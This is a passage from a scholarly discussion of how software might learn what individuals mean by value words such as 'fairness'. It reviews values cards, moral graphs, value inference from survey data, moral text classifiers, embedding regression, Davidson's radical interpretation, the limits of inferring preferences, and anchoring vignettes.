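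Discovery and construction can both occur in one conversation. Suppose Owen has never considered whether a member who was ill throughout July should get credit for the hours she would have worked, and the software asks him. If he says no however the software phrases the question, and says no again a month later, the software has probably discovered part of what he already meant by fairness. If he says yes when the software mentions that some gardens give such credit, and no when it mentions that people might abuse the rule, he had no settled view and the phrasing determined his answer.

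An experiment could measure how often each happens by giving participants different suggestions at random, checking whether their labels shift towards those suggestions, and asking them to label the same runs again some weeks later. Neither study did this. The answer would matter most for a system with many users, because a language model that offers everyone the same suggestions may gradually make their meanings more alike.

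A meaning that someone forms in conversation can still be worth learning. Gallie thought that people could have good reasons for changing sides over a contested word, and Owen might well endorse a definition more firmly after considering the sick member. A designer can easily record which features each person raised and which they only accepted from a list. Blair and colleagues' system already keeps this information, since the whole conversation remains in the prompt.

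### Describing what a person attends to

People's answers seem to be unstable in other settings too. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input on AI, and reported that many of them found people's views changed often. One team tried to find what underlies these changeable opinions by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the result in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

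They argue that a word like "honesty" or "justice" gives a language model too little guidance, and that slogans mostly indicate which side someone is on. They instead use the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and that it allows for intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value on this definition, because only it reflects something she cherishes.

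Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policies" for the things a person attends to when making a choice. They keep the policies that she considers part of living well and drop those that only help her get something else. They define a value as a set of the remaining policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. They write each value on a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to.

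Their example splits honesty into three cards. A person with the first card pays attention to the limits of her evidence and to the line between fact and speculation. A person with the second looks for precise wording that others won't misread, and for chances for them to share what they know. A person with the third notices whether her words feel true to herself, even when saying them is risky. All three would say that they value honesty. In the garden, Ruth's card for fairness might include signs that a household is running short of food, and Owen's might include work that nobody has thanked a member for.

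A values card doesn't order any options, so it is not yet a grounding. Somebody still has to decide which of two plans gives more attention to unthanked work, and two readers might decide differently. But the card narrows the possible readings a good deal, and the person it describes can check it, which she can't do with a neural network's parameters.

People rarely describe their values in this form unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4 to interview them. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what the system should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. If a participant replied with a slogan or rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects,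 when the participant had lived by the value, or whom they admired for it. It then drafted a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had started with a statement like "Abortion is murder".

The researchers consider it an advantage that the interview leads people from slogans to something more personal, but it may also change what they said. In one comparison, the researchers set the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a criterion from their interviews, to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. The two rank answers differently. Advice to talk to a thoughtful grandmother satisfies the criterion, but not the rule if she and the religious leader disagree. Someone who believes that certain acts are simply forbidden has a conviction about what to do, which doesn't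 fit easily on a card that lists things to attend to.

### Which value is wiser

To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues connect them in a "moral graph". An arrow from one card to another means that most participants who considered the pair judged the second value wiser in a particular context. They define value A as wiser than value B for someone if she no longer needs B once she has learned to choose by A. This could be, for example, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with other concerns. In one part of the graph, participants judged it wiser to help a user put her own understanding into words than to give her a list of diverse viewpoints.

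Participants judged stories written by GPT-4 rather than the cards alone. In each story, a fictional person moves from one value to another. To write it, GPT-4 stated what both values were really about, what the change clarified, and how the items on the first card carry over to the second. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, or answered "not sure".

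The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. A value ranks higher if it is judged wiser than values that were themselves judged wiser than others. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, some of the support for A passes to D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by following a chain of referrals to the best candidate, with each person naming someone better suited. The method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from step to step, and they say this assumption needs more research.

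The researchers ran the process with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people where their card stood relative to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

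These are good results for a process that covered abortion, but they measure only approval. Nobody tested whether a card predicts how its owner would judge new answers, as Blair and colleagues did when they tested their reward models on held-out runs. A participant may approve of a card because it captures what she means or because it flatters her, and "CLARITY that comes from carefully distinguishing facts vs. speculations" would flatter most people. The count of 85 values also depends on how the researchers merged similar cards, which amounts to deciding when two people mean the same thing.

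One test of whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them has a similar weakness. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own and other scenarios, and chose the values that would be wise in their own. They picked cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from their own 38.2%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise. But the software had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would help bring the two rates closer together. Cards that sound wise in any situation would also produce this result, and they would give a system little guidance about a particular situation.

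The researchers also looked for signs that values from people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22%, or about 13. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

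The problem of suggestion is worse with the stories, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, whereas Blair and colleagues' system offers alternatives. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the process, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by having the model write every story in both directions. If participants called the move from A to B wise and the reverse move equally wise, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing skill.

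A moral graph also doesn't separate what a value means from how important it is. A card that wins because it balances honesty with tact includes a judgement about how much each counts. People may think about such choices this way, but a system couldn't learn from the card what its owner means by honesty itself.

### From cards to trained models

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. One plan was to identify the context of each conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for it, and have people or a language model rate possible answers by how well they follow the card. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, was only a partial step toward this. It is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, which the institute trained to mark the passages in its answers that particular attentional policies inspired. The training conversations were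 synthetic, and a language model chose the policies through a chain of prompts, so the released model uses the format of the values cards but not the values that the 500 Americans described.

By the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues were presenting the cards as an example of "thick models of value", their term for representations that specify what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. They describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The paper's core contributors include all three people who devised the cards.

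## Learning from texts and stated reasons

Interviewing people about their values takes time, even when a chatbot does it. But many people have already written down what they think and why, in surveys, posts and speeches, and a system can read thousands of these texts. It usually can't ask the writers what they meant, so it has to infer what a value means to them, and how important it is, from text they wrote for other purposes.

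### A ranking of values with the meanings already supplied

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide the task of inferring values into three steps. The first identifies the values relevant to a decision, such as freedom and safety for a set of COVID-19 rules. The second estimates how each person ranks those values, and the third combines the individual rankings into one for the society. The researchers use people's actions and the reasons people give for them as data. They prefer this to questionnaires because people asked directly about their values often give incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match what they do.

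They call each person's ranking a value system. It orders values by importance and doesn't order the options. It contains less information than a set of weights. Someone who knows only that Lena puts speed above comfort can't tell how much comfort she would give up for a faster route.

None of the three steps shows what a value means to a particular person. The researchers recognise that people interpret values differently in different contexts, and they recommend listing and defining values separately for each context. But everyone within a context gets the same definitions. In the existing method they describe, a small group of experts identifies the values from what participants have written.

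In one example of the framework, Amber takes part in an online discussion of the COVID-19 rules. Her software agent detects that her estimated ranking of values differs greatly from the society's and looks for the cause. The list may lack a value she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the society. The agent can then ask her, for example, why she supported a particular proposal.

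The researchers leave out another possible cause. Amber may rank safety where everyone else does but mean something different by it. If she means protection from infection and most others mean a secure income, she will vote differently from them, and the system will account for her votes by moving safety up or down her ranking.

### When reasons and choices disagree

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tries the second step on real data. The data come from a spring 2020 survey of 1,376 people on energy policy for Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands. Each participant had 100 points to divide among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to residents or the market. Of the participants, 876 also explained at least one choice in writing, giving 3,229 explanations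 in total. Four annotators marked the values they found in these explanations and agreed on a list of 18. The researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

To infer values from points, a system needs data on which values each option serves. The researchers recorded this in a table of ones and zeros, entering a one if annotators had found the value in at least 20 explanations of the option. A person's score for a value is the total number of points she gave to the options linked to that value.

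This table is the closest the method comes to a grounding, but it is coarse. It links leadership equally to letting the municipality take the lead and to leaving matters to residents, although the annotators found leadership in 349 explanations for the first option and 40 for the second.

Everyone starts with the same table linking options to values, and each person's written reasons then change her own copy. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to the municipality option and 40 to generating energy at a few large sites, and her only written reason is that somebody has to take charge. The table links the municipality option to all five values, and the large sites only to cost-effectiveness and nature.

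| Value | Score from her points alone | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Based on her points alone, leadership ranks below two values she didn't mention. Liscio and colleagues give her stated reason priority, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. They infer that if a value had influenced her choice, she would have mentioned it. The method therefore removes the links between the municipality option and the two values that outranked leadership. It then breaks ties in favour of values she mentioned, which puts leadership first.

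As a side effect of the correction, cooperation and self-determination now rank above cost-effectiveness and nature, although she mentioned none of the four. Cooperation and self-determination keep their points only because they started tied with leadership. The method also treats her not mentioning a value as evidence that it is irrelevant, when she may have thought it too obvious to mention.

To test the results, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged (kappa = 0.247). On those 122, the full method, which also corrects for conflicts between the reasons given for different options, matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. Counting how often each value appeared in a person's reasons did almost as well, so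 the choices added little.

The points were an easy baseline to beat because cost-effectiveness is linked to every option, so it gets all 100 points and ranks first or ties for first whatever a person chooses. The evaluators also relied on the same written reasons as the method, and nobody asked the participants themselves. If residents gave public-spirited reasons for choices they made to save money, the evaluators and the method would probably have made the same mistake.

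On the garden committee, written reasons would distinguish Owen, who would write about fairness, from Joan, who would write about privacy. But if an annotator reduced each explanation to a label, Ruth and Owen would both get "fairness", even though they mean different things by it. The system could then rank fairness first for both and couldn't explain their opposite votes. The difference might well be in the parts of their explanations that the annotator left out.

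### Asking people about the conflict

When someone's choices conflict with her stated reasons, the system may have misread her explanation. The conflict can also be real, because she acted against her values or because she and the system make different assumptions about which values an option serves. Liscio and colleagues propose asking people about these conflicts, starting with those whose value rankings from choices and from reasons are furthest apart. They measure the difference with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite orders and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20.

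The only test of the idea was a simulation. A Dutch language model learned to label the values in explanations, and labels that annotators had already assigned stood in for participants' answers about whether the model's labels were right. The model started with labelled explanations from 10% of the available participants and received those of another 39 people in each round. Choosing the people with the largest conflicts worked no better than choosing at random, either for labelling explanations or for estimating rankings.

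The distance measure may be the main cause, because it counts missing information as disagreement. If someone mentions no values in her reasons, all five tie in the ranking based on them. That ranking is at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties, half the maximum, even though she hasn't contradicted anything. The average distance in the survey was 8.0, and the procedure did tend to select people who had written few explanations. The procedure might work better if the measure counted only pairs of values that both rankings put in a definite order, since a pair ordered differently in the two rankings is a real contradiction to ask about.

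### What a classifier learns about moral words

The language model in the simulation was a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new texts. With such programs, researchers can look for values in far more writing than annotators could read. But a classifier trained on tweets about a hurricane may have learned signs of loyalty or fairness that don't apply to tweets about a protest.

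In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) developed a way to compare what classifiers learn about morality from texts on different subjects. They used seven sets of English tweets, 35,108 in total, on subjects including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled the tweets with ten moral elements from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of morality. The elements are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and the five opposing vices.

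The researchers trained one classifier for each subject. To measure a word's influence on a label, they compared the classifier's predictions with and without the word, alongside different sets of the tweet's other words, and added up the results over all the tweets. This produced a list of words for each moral element and subject, with a number for each word's influence. They then calculated the distance between the lists for two subjects.

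"Equality" was a strong sign of fairness in both the All Lives Matter and the Black Lives Matter tweets. "Treason" was a strong sign of betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where its influence was 24.6 standard deviations above the average word's, compared with only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets. The words that signaled subversion differed most, and included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter set and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter set. The researchers conclude that subversion is something bad in the first set and something to encourage in the second.

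A group of 159 people compared the most influential words for different subjects. Their similarity judgements had an average correlation of 0.4 with the calculated distances, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. The distances also helped predict how well a classifier trained on one subject would work on another. Greater distance generally meant worse performance, with a correlation of −0.79. This relation was reversed for the Baltimore protests and for hate speech, two datasets with few tweets for most of the moral labels.

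The distance formula complicates these comparisons because it divides the Euclidean distance between two lists by the number of words they share. If the typical gap per word stays the same, Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of the number of words, so four times as many shared words would halve the result. Two subjects can therefore look closer just because they share more words.

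These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse a classifier. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) found that a classifier can transfer what it has learned to a new subject but may forget what it learned about earlier ones.

Conclusions about what a community means are harder to draw. The labels record how annotators read the tweets, and the seven sets group tweets by topic rather than by the writer's community. A tweet about All Lives Matter may be criticising it. Even if each set came from one movement, the word "equality" would show only that a tweet was about fairness, and two movements could both use it while disagreeing about which policies treat people equally. The matching study with Brazilian and British students had the same limit.

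### The company a word keeps

A system can also compare how groups of speakers use a value word, without any value labels, by looking at the words around it. Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023) do this in *Embedding Regression* with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Embeddings normally require a lot of text, but their method can produce one from a single use of a word.

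The method takes the words on either side, for example six in each direction, and looks up their embeddings, which somebody has already computed from a large collection such as Wikipedia. It averages them into a list u and calculates

v = A u

where the matrix A reduces the effect of very common words. The result, v, represents that one use of the word. In a politician's memoirs, "bill" would get one embedding where the surrounding words are "voted" and "passed", and a different one where they are "wine" and "paid".

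Each use then becomes one observation in a regression. For speeches in the United States Congress during the Obama years, the researchers fitted

Y = β₀ + β₁ Republican + β₂ Male + E

where each row of Y is the embedding of one use and E is the error. The coefficient β₁ is itself a list of numbers, and its length measures how differently the two parties use the word, after allowing for the speaker's gender. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly reassigned the embeddings to speakers 100 times and counted how often this produced a larger one.

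Of the three political words they tested, "immigration" differed most between the parties, ahead of "abortion" and "marriage". The words closest to its Democratic embedding included "reform", "overhaul" and "bipartisan", and those closest to its Republican embedding included "enforce" and "laws". Party made more difference than gender. When they replaced party with a score for how liberal or conservative each speaker was, the embedding moved gradually from "reform" towards "enforce" as the speakers became more conservative.

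Republicans and Democrats could agree on who counts as an immigrant but want different laws, and the words they use around "immigration" would still differ. So a difference in the surrounding words doesn't show that the parties mean different things by "immigration". Rodriguez and colleagues use "meaning" in a thin sense, for the distribution of words around a term, and say that researchers have to interpret the differences themselves. This is necessary because the party difference was also statistically significant, though much smaller, for "and" and "but", and nobody thinks the parties mean different things by those words.

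Random variation can also exaggerate a difference. Even if two groups use a word in exactly the same way, their average embeddings will differ somewhat by chance, and more when the word is rare. According to the software's page on CRAN, an archive of packages for the statistical language R, the usual distance measures are biased. The latest version of the software includes a correction that Green and colleagues published in 2025.

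"Equality" is closer to the value words that a system would need to learn. Rodriguez and colleagues traced the word through summaries of New York Times articles from 1855 to 2016. In the earliest period its nearest neighbours included "abolition", "slavery" and "amendment", and in the latest they included "gender", "gays" and "transgender". The surrounding words would change whether "equality" had acquired a new meaning or writers had applied its old meaning to people whom earlier writers had ignored. The father in Dworkin's example expected the second kind of change when he told his children to be fair.

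The results for "empire" are similarly ambiguous. British and American legislators' uses of the word diverged around 1950, when the British were still discussing their own empire and the Americans had turned to the Soviet one. Both groups may have meant rule over other peoples but had different rulers in mind.

The method can also miss a difference in meaning, because averaging the surrounding words ignores their order. "It is fair to divide by need" and "It is not fair to divide by need" contain almost the same words. If Ruth and Owen argued in the garden's newsletter, each would probably use "fair" near both "need" and "hours", so their embeddings of "fair" could be nearly identical. Embeddings seem more useful for finding words to ask people about than for determining what people mean by them.

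### Having a language model read for values

Large language models can account for "not" and the rest of the sentence. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a test in which a model read people's casual conversations with a chatbot and predicted their answers to a questionnaire on a 19-value version of Schwartz's list. The people also filled in the questionnaire themselves, so this study, unlike the Dutch survey study, compares the model's reading with the writers' own account of their values.

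Its results for two closely related values were similar on one measure of agreement but very different on another. Predictions were within one category of the person's answer 73.0% of the time for self-direction in action (the freedom to determine one's own actions) and 74.6% of the time for self-direction in thought (the freedom to develop one's own ideas). But weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, was 0.32 for action and only 0.01 for thought.

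A model can get this combination of results by predicting a high score for everybody. If most people say they value thinking for themselves, such predictions will usually be close, but they won't show who values it more than others. The study counts alignment on a value as high if at least 70% of predictions are within one category or kappa is at least 0.41, so self-direction in thought qualifies despite a kappa near zero. People's answers to the different questions about this value were also barely consistent with one another, which left the model little to predict.

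What someone writes is sometimes a better guide to their values than their questionnaire answers. One participant, discussing his decision to do a PhD, said that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat", and conceded that the model sometimes captured his actual stance better than his own answers did. When text and questionnaire disagree, the model may have misread the text or the person may have described himself inaccurately, and we can't tell which from agreement figures. Other people's readings aren't a firm standard either. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) had people rate how strongly model-written answers emphasised particular values, and reports a kappa of only 0.10 between raters and 0.21 between raters and a language model.

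Even perfect predictions of people's questionnaire answers would not show what they mean by a value word, because the questionnaire measures only how important each value is to them. To test whether a model had learned what Ruth and Owen mean by fairness, researchers could have it read their messages and predict which of two plans each would call fairer. They could then ask Ruth and Owen and compare their answers with the predictions.

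## Telling a difference in meaning from a difference in importance

Two people can make the same choice in every possible case and still differ both in what they mean by a value word, such as "fair", and in how much they care about it. So a system with a long record of someone's choices may still need to ask her which plan she considers fairer.

### Two people who always choose alike

Ana and Ben help run another garden. They judge each plan for dividing the crates by two features, both scored from 0 to 1: how well it meets need (n) and how well it rewards contribution (c). Both use the value words "fairness" and "effort", and they agree that a plan serves effort to the extent that it rewards contribution. But Ana thinks a fair plan gives need and contribution equal consideration, while Ben thinks it considers only need.

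| | Fairness score | Weight on fairness | Effort score | Weight on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (n + c)/2 | 0.8 | c | 0.2 |
| Ben | n | 0.4 | c | 0.6 |

Ana's total for a plan is 0.8(n + c)/2 + 0.2c, which simplifies to 0.4n + 0.6c. Ben's total is also 0.4n + 0.6c, so the two of them rank all plans identically. They would also be equally likely to make any given mistake, because the Bradley-Terry formula derives the probability of a choice from the gap between totals, and their gaps are the same. Owen and Joan also voted alike, but a change in circumstances would have led them to vote differently. Ana and Ben would still agree on how to rank any new plan that differed from the others only in n and c.

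The problem is a general one. Write a person's groundings as a matrix G, with a row for each value and a column for each feature, and her weights as a row W. Her total for a plan with features x is then W G x. For any invertible matrix M,

W G = (W M⁻¹)(M G)

so someone with weights W M⁻¹ and groundings M G would give every plan the same total as she does. Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2), and her G has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Let M have the rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). Then M G has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W M⁻¹ is (0.4, 0.6), which are Ben's groundings and weights. In words, M replaces Ana's fairness score with twice that score minus her effort score, and the result is n. Choices reveal the product W G, but they don't reveal how it divides into weights and groundings.

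Not every M produces a believable person. The weights can't be negative, and a designer might also reject a grounding on which a plan becomes less fair the more it rewards work. Suppose she requires fairness to be a mixture, a × n + (1 − a) × c, with a between 0 and 1, and leaves effort as c. The total is 0.4n + 0.6c whenever a times the weight on fairness equals 0.4, so the weight on fairness could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Ben is at the lower end of that range. Someone at the upper end cares only about fairness and takes it to mean 0.4n + 0.6c.

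Watching more people may not help, even if they all share one grounding, because the equation still holds when W has a row for each person. For anyone with Ana's groundings, a person with Ben's could make the same choices by putting half as much weight on fairness and the rest on effort. A whole town that meant what Ana means could therefore make the same choices as a town that meant what Ben means. But a person with Ben's groundings doesn't always have a match with Ana's. Someone whose total is 0.7n + 0.3c fits Ben's groundings with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but would need weights of 1.4 and −0.4 to fit Ana's. If the whole town shares one grounding, that person's choices are enough to rule out Ana's.

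A single value comparison distinguishes Ana's view of fairness from Ben's much better. Plan X meets need fully and ignores work (n = 1, c = 0), while plan Y does fairly well on both (n = 0.6, c = 0.8). Ana and Ben both choose Y, by 0.72 to 0.40. But Ana's fairness scores are 0.5 for X and 0.7 for Y, so she calls Y fairer, while Ben's are 1 and 0.6, so he calls X fairer.

Their answers also narrow the weights. If fairness is a mixture, X is fairer than Y only if a is greater than 2/3. Ben's answer therefore means his weight on fairness is between 0.4 and 0.6, and Ana's means hers is between 0.6 and 1. If Ana added that X is exactly as fair as a plan with n = 0.6 and c = 0.4, her a would have to be 0.5 and her weight on fairness 0.8, though only in the units the designer chose.

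Ana also chose Y, so she may simply call whatever she prefers "fair". A different pair of plans would test this. She should choose a plan with n = 0.2 and c = 0.8 over one with n = 1 and c = 0.1, by 0.56 to 0.46, but call the rejected plan fairer, by 0.55 to 0.50. If she instead calls the chosen plan fairer, she is probably using the word for her overall preference.

The ambiguity in people's choices matters when software has to do more than predict what Ana and Ben choose now. If the committee told the software to make plan Y fairer, Ana and Ben would want different changes. Or if a grant started paying the gardeners for their hours, Ana and Ben might both see no further reason to reward effort. Judging by fairness alone, Ana would then keep Y and Ben would switch to X. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the groundings from value comparisons before they apply inverse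 reinforcement learning to anyone's behaviour.

### Inferring belief, desire and meaning together

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a harder version of this problem, which he called radical interpretation. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language has to infer what the speaker believes, wants and means, all from the same evidence. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, he argues that none of the three can be analysed in terms of the other two.

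Davidson's model is decision theory. He says people prefer one course of action to another because of the value they set on its possible consequences and how strongly they expect those consequences to follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought a belief and a desire together make up the reason for a single action. Joan's reason for her vote combines a desire for privacy with a belief that division by need would mean asking about income.

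The interpreter starts with the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. This lets her hold his beliefs fixed while she learns what his words mean. If a stranger says the same sentence whenever rain begins, and she assumes that he has noticed the rain and is sincere, she can infer that the sentence probably means that it is raining.

People's factual beliefs can also mislead a system that learns value words. Ana might call Y fairer only because she thinks its recipients are hungrier than Ben thinks they are. This is a disagreement about facts, like the one over juice that Rane and colleagues describe. A designer therefore has to check that people agree on the facts before treating their value comparisons as evidence of what a word means to them.

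The principle of charity is less useful for interpreting what people say about values than what they say about rain. If Ruth interprets Owen charitably, she may assume that he sees what is fair as clearly as she does. She must then find another reason for his vote, such as privacy, which would be right about Joan but wrong about Owen. If she assumes instead that Owen weighs his values as she does, she will conclude that he means something different by "fair", which would be right about Owen, but the same reasoning would be wrong about Joan. The principle gives her no basis for choosing whether to hold meaning or importance constant. It doesn't help with Ana and Ben's choices either, since each of them would be equally sensible under the other's description. However, Davidson's interpreter can also observe which sentences a speaker accepts, and Ana accepts "Y is fairer than X" while Ben rejects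 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether radical interpretation could succeed even with unlimited evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, dispute an argument associated with David Lewis and Davidson that someone who knew all the physical truths could work out what any agent believes, desires and means. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, describes how a meeting with the philosopher Stig Kanger led Davidson to modify the theory, and thinks it still faces serious difficulties.

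### People who choose badly

The example of Ana and Ben assumes that people usually choose the plan with the higher total. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a system could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and forgetfulness. An observer sees only her behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

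Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer that already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't teach it anything. Any reward function still fits the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always behaves as the person does.

Four explanations predict Joan's behaviour perfectly, including her vote for the logbook. The sensible one is that she cares about privacy and picks a good way to protect it. But she might want nothing and vote by reflex, or she might want to perform each of her actions for its own sake. Or she might detest privacy, and everything else she seems to value, and have such terrible judgement that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

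Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. If a pair fits a person's behaviour, a program can generate that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The reflex explanation and the one about actions for their own sake add only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation in which Joan wants the opposite of what she seems to want adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible one.

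A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain much more than an absurd one, because it must say when the person errs and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations.

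The results about the absurd explanations depend on a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they offer qualitative reasons for thinking so. But the minus signs would cause trouble even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, because its mirror image would be about as simple, and a system that acted on the mirror image would give Joan the opposite of what she wants.

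They conclude that a system needs assumptions it can't deduce from observation, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People evidently make such assumptions too, since they judge one another irrational all the time and often agree.

Asking questions still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. When Ana says that Y is fairer, a system learns what she means by "fair" only if she usually answers the question she was asked. Assuming this is much weaker than assuming that she acts on her values all day long, which is probably the best argument for value comparisons. But the assumption can still fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values, and that some people who had judged a choice rational changed their minds after hearing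 an argument. A designer can at least look for such effects by varying the order of the questions and repeating some of them later.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

People who mean the same thing by a word can still give different answers if one of them is stricter. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with answers like "a little" and "a lot". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves and then rate the people in the vignettes on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, differences in those ratings should show how differently respondents use the scale.

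One of their questions asks how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five answers run from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The vignettes describe five people who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

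The simplest correction replaces a respondent's rating of herself with her position among the imaginary people. With Moses, Jane and Alison, a respondent who rates herself below Moses gets a 1, one who ties with Moses gets a 2, one between Moses and Jane gets a 3, and so on up to 7 for anyone above Alison. Suppose one person says she has a lot of say but rates herself between Moses and Jane, while another says he has little say but rates himself between Jane and Alison. The correction gives her a 3 and him a 5, which reverses the order of their self-ratings.

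King and colleagues tried this on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones in 2002. In the uncorrected answers, the Mexicans reported less say in government than the Chinese. Yet Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers widely declared free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. The correction reversed the result and showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents thought they had less say than Moses. Political say has no objective measure to check the correction against, but eyesight does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) reports that King and colleagues found corrected ratings of eyesight matched measured vision better than uncorrected ones.

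The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each respondent rates herself and the imaginary people by the same standard. Someone who feels inferior to Alison and requires more of herself before claiming "a lot of say" violates this assumption. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents see the same level of the quality in each vignette, apart from random error. If some respondents thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about influence through personal connections, their ratings couldn't serve as a common anchor. King and colleagues say that if a concept means completely different things in different cultures, no procedure, including theirs, will make the answers comparable.

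For a value word, vignette equivalence means that people share a grounding for the word. Anchoring vignettes can therefore correct for differences in strictness among people who already mean the same thing, but they can't make Ana's ratings of fairness comparable with Ben's, because Ana and Ben mean different things by "fairness". Anchoring vignettes could have helped in the study of 21 people's ideas of respect, where yes-or-no labels might have differed because some participants were stricter than others.

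The data could also reveal differences in meaning if researchers didn't discard those differences. With plans X and Y as vignettes, Ana would rate Y higher and Ben would rate X higher. The simple correction treats vignettes that a respondent puts in an unexpected order as tied. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, a comparison between countries, also describes participants who rank the characters differently from what the researchers intended. Some of these reversals must come from carelessness, but a reversal that a person repeats is evidence about her grounding. A system could first group people by how they order the vignettes, then correct for strictness within each group.

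The correction needs more than agreement on the order. Two groups might both rank Alison above Jane, but one might see a small gap between them and the other a large one. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues take a stricter test from earlier work. It fixes the position of one vignette for everyone and estimates how far from it each group places the others. If the groups read the vignettes alike, these distances should be the same across groups.

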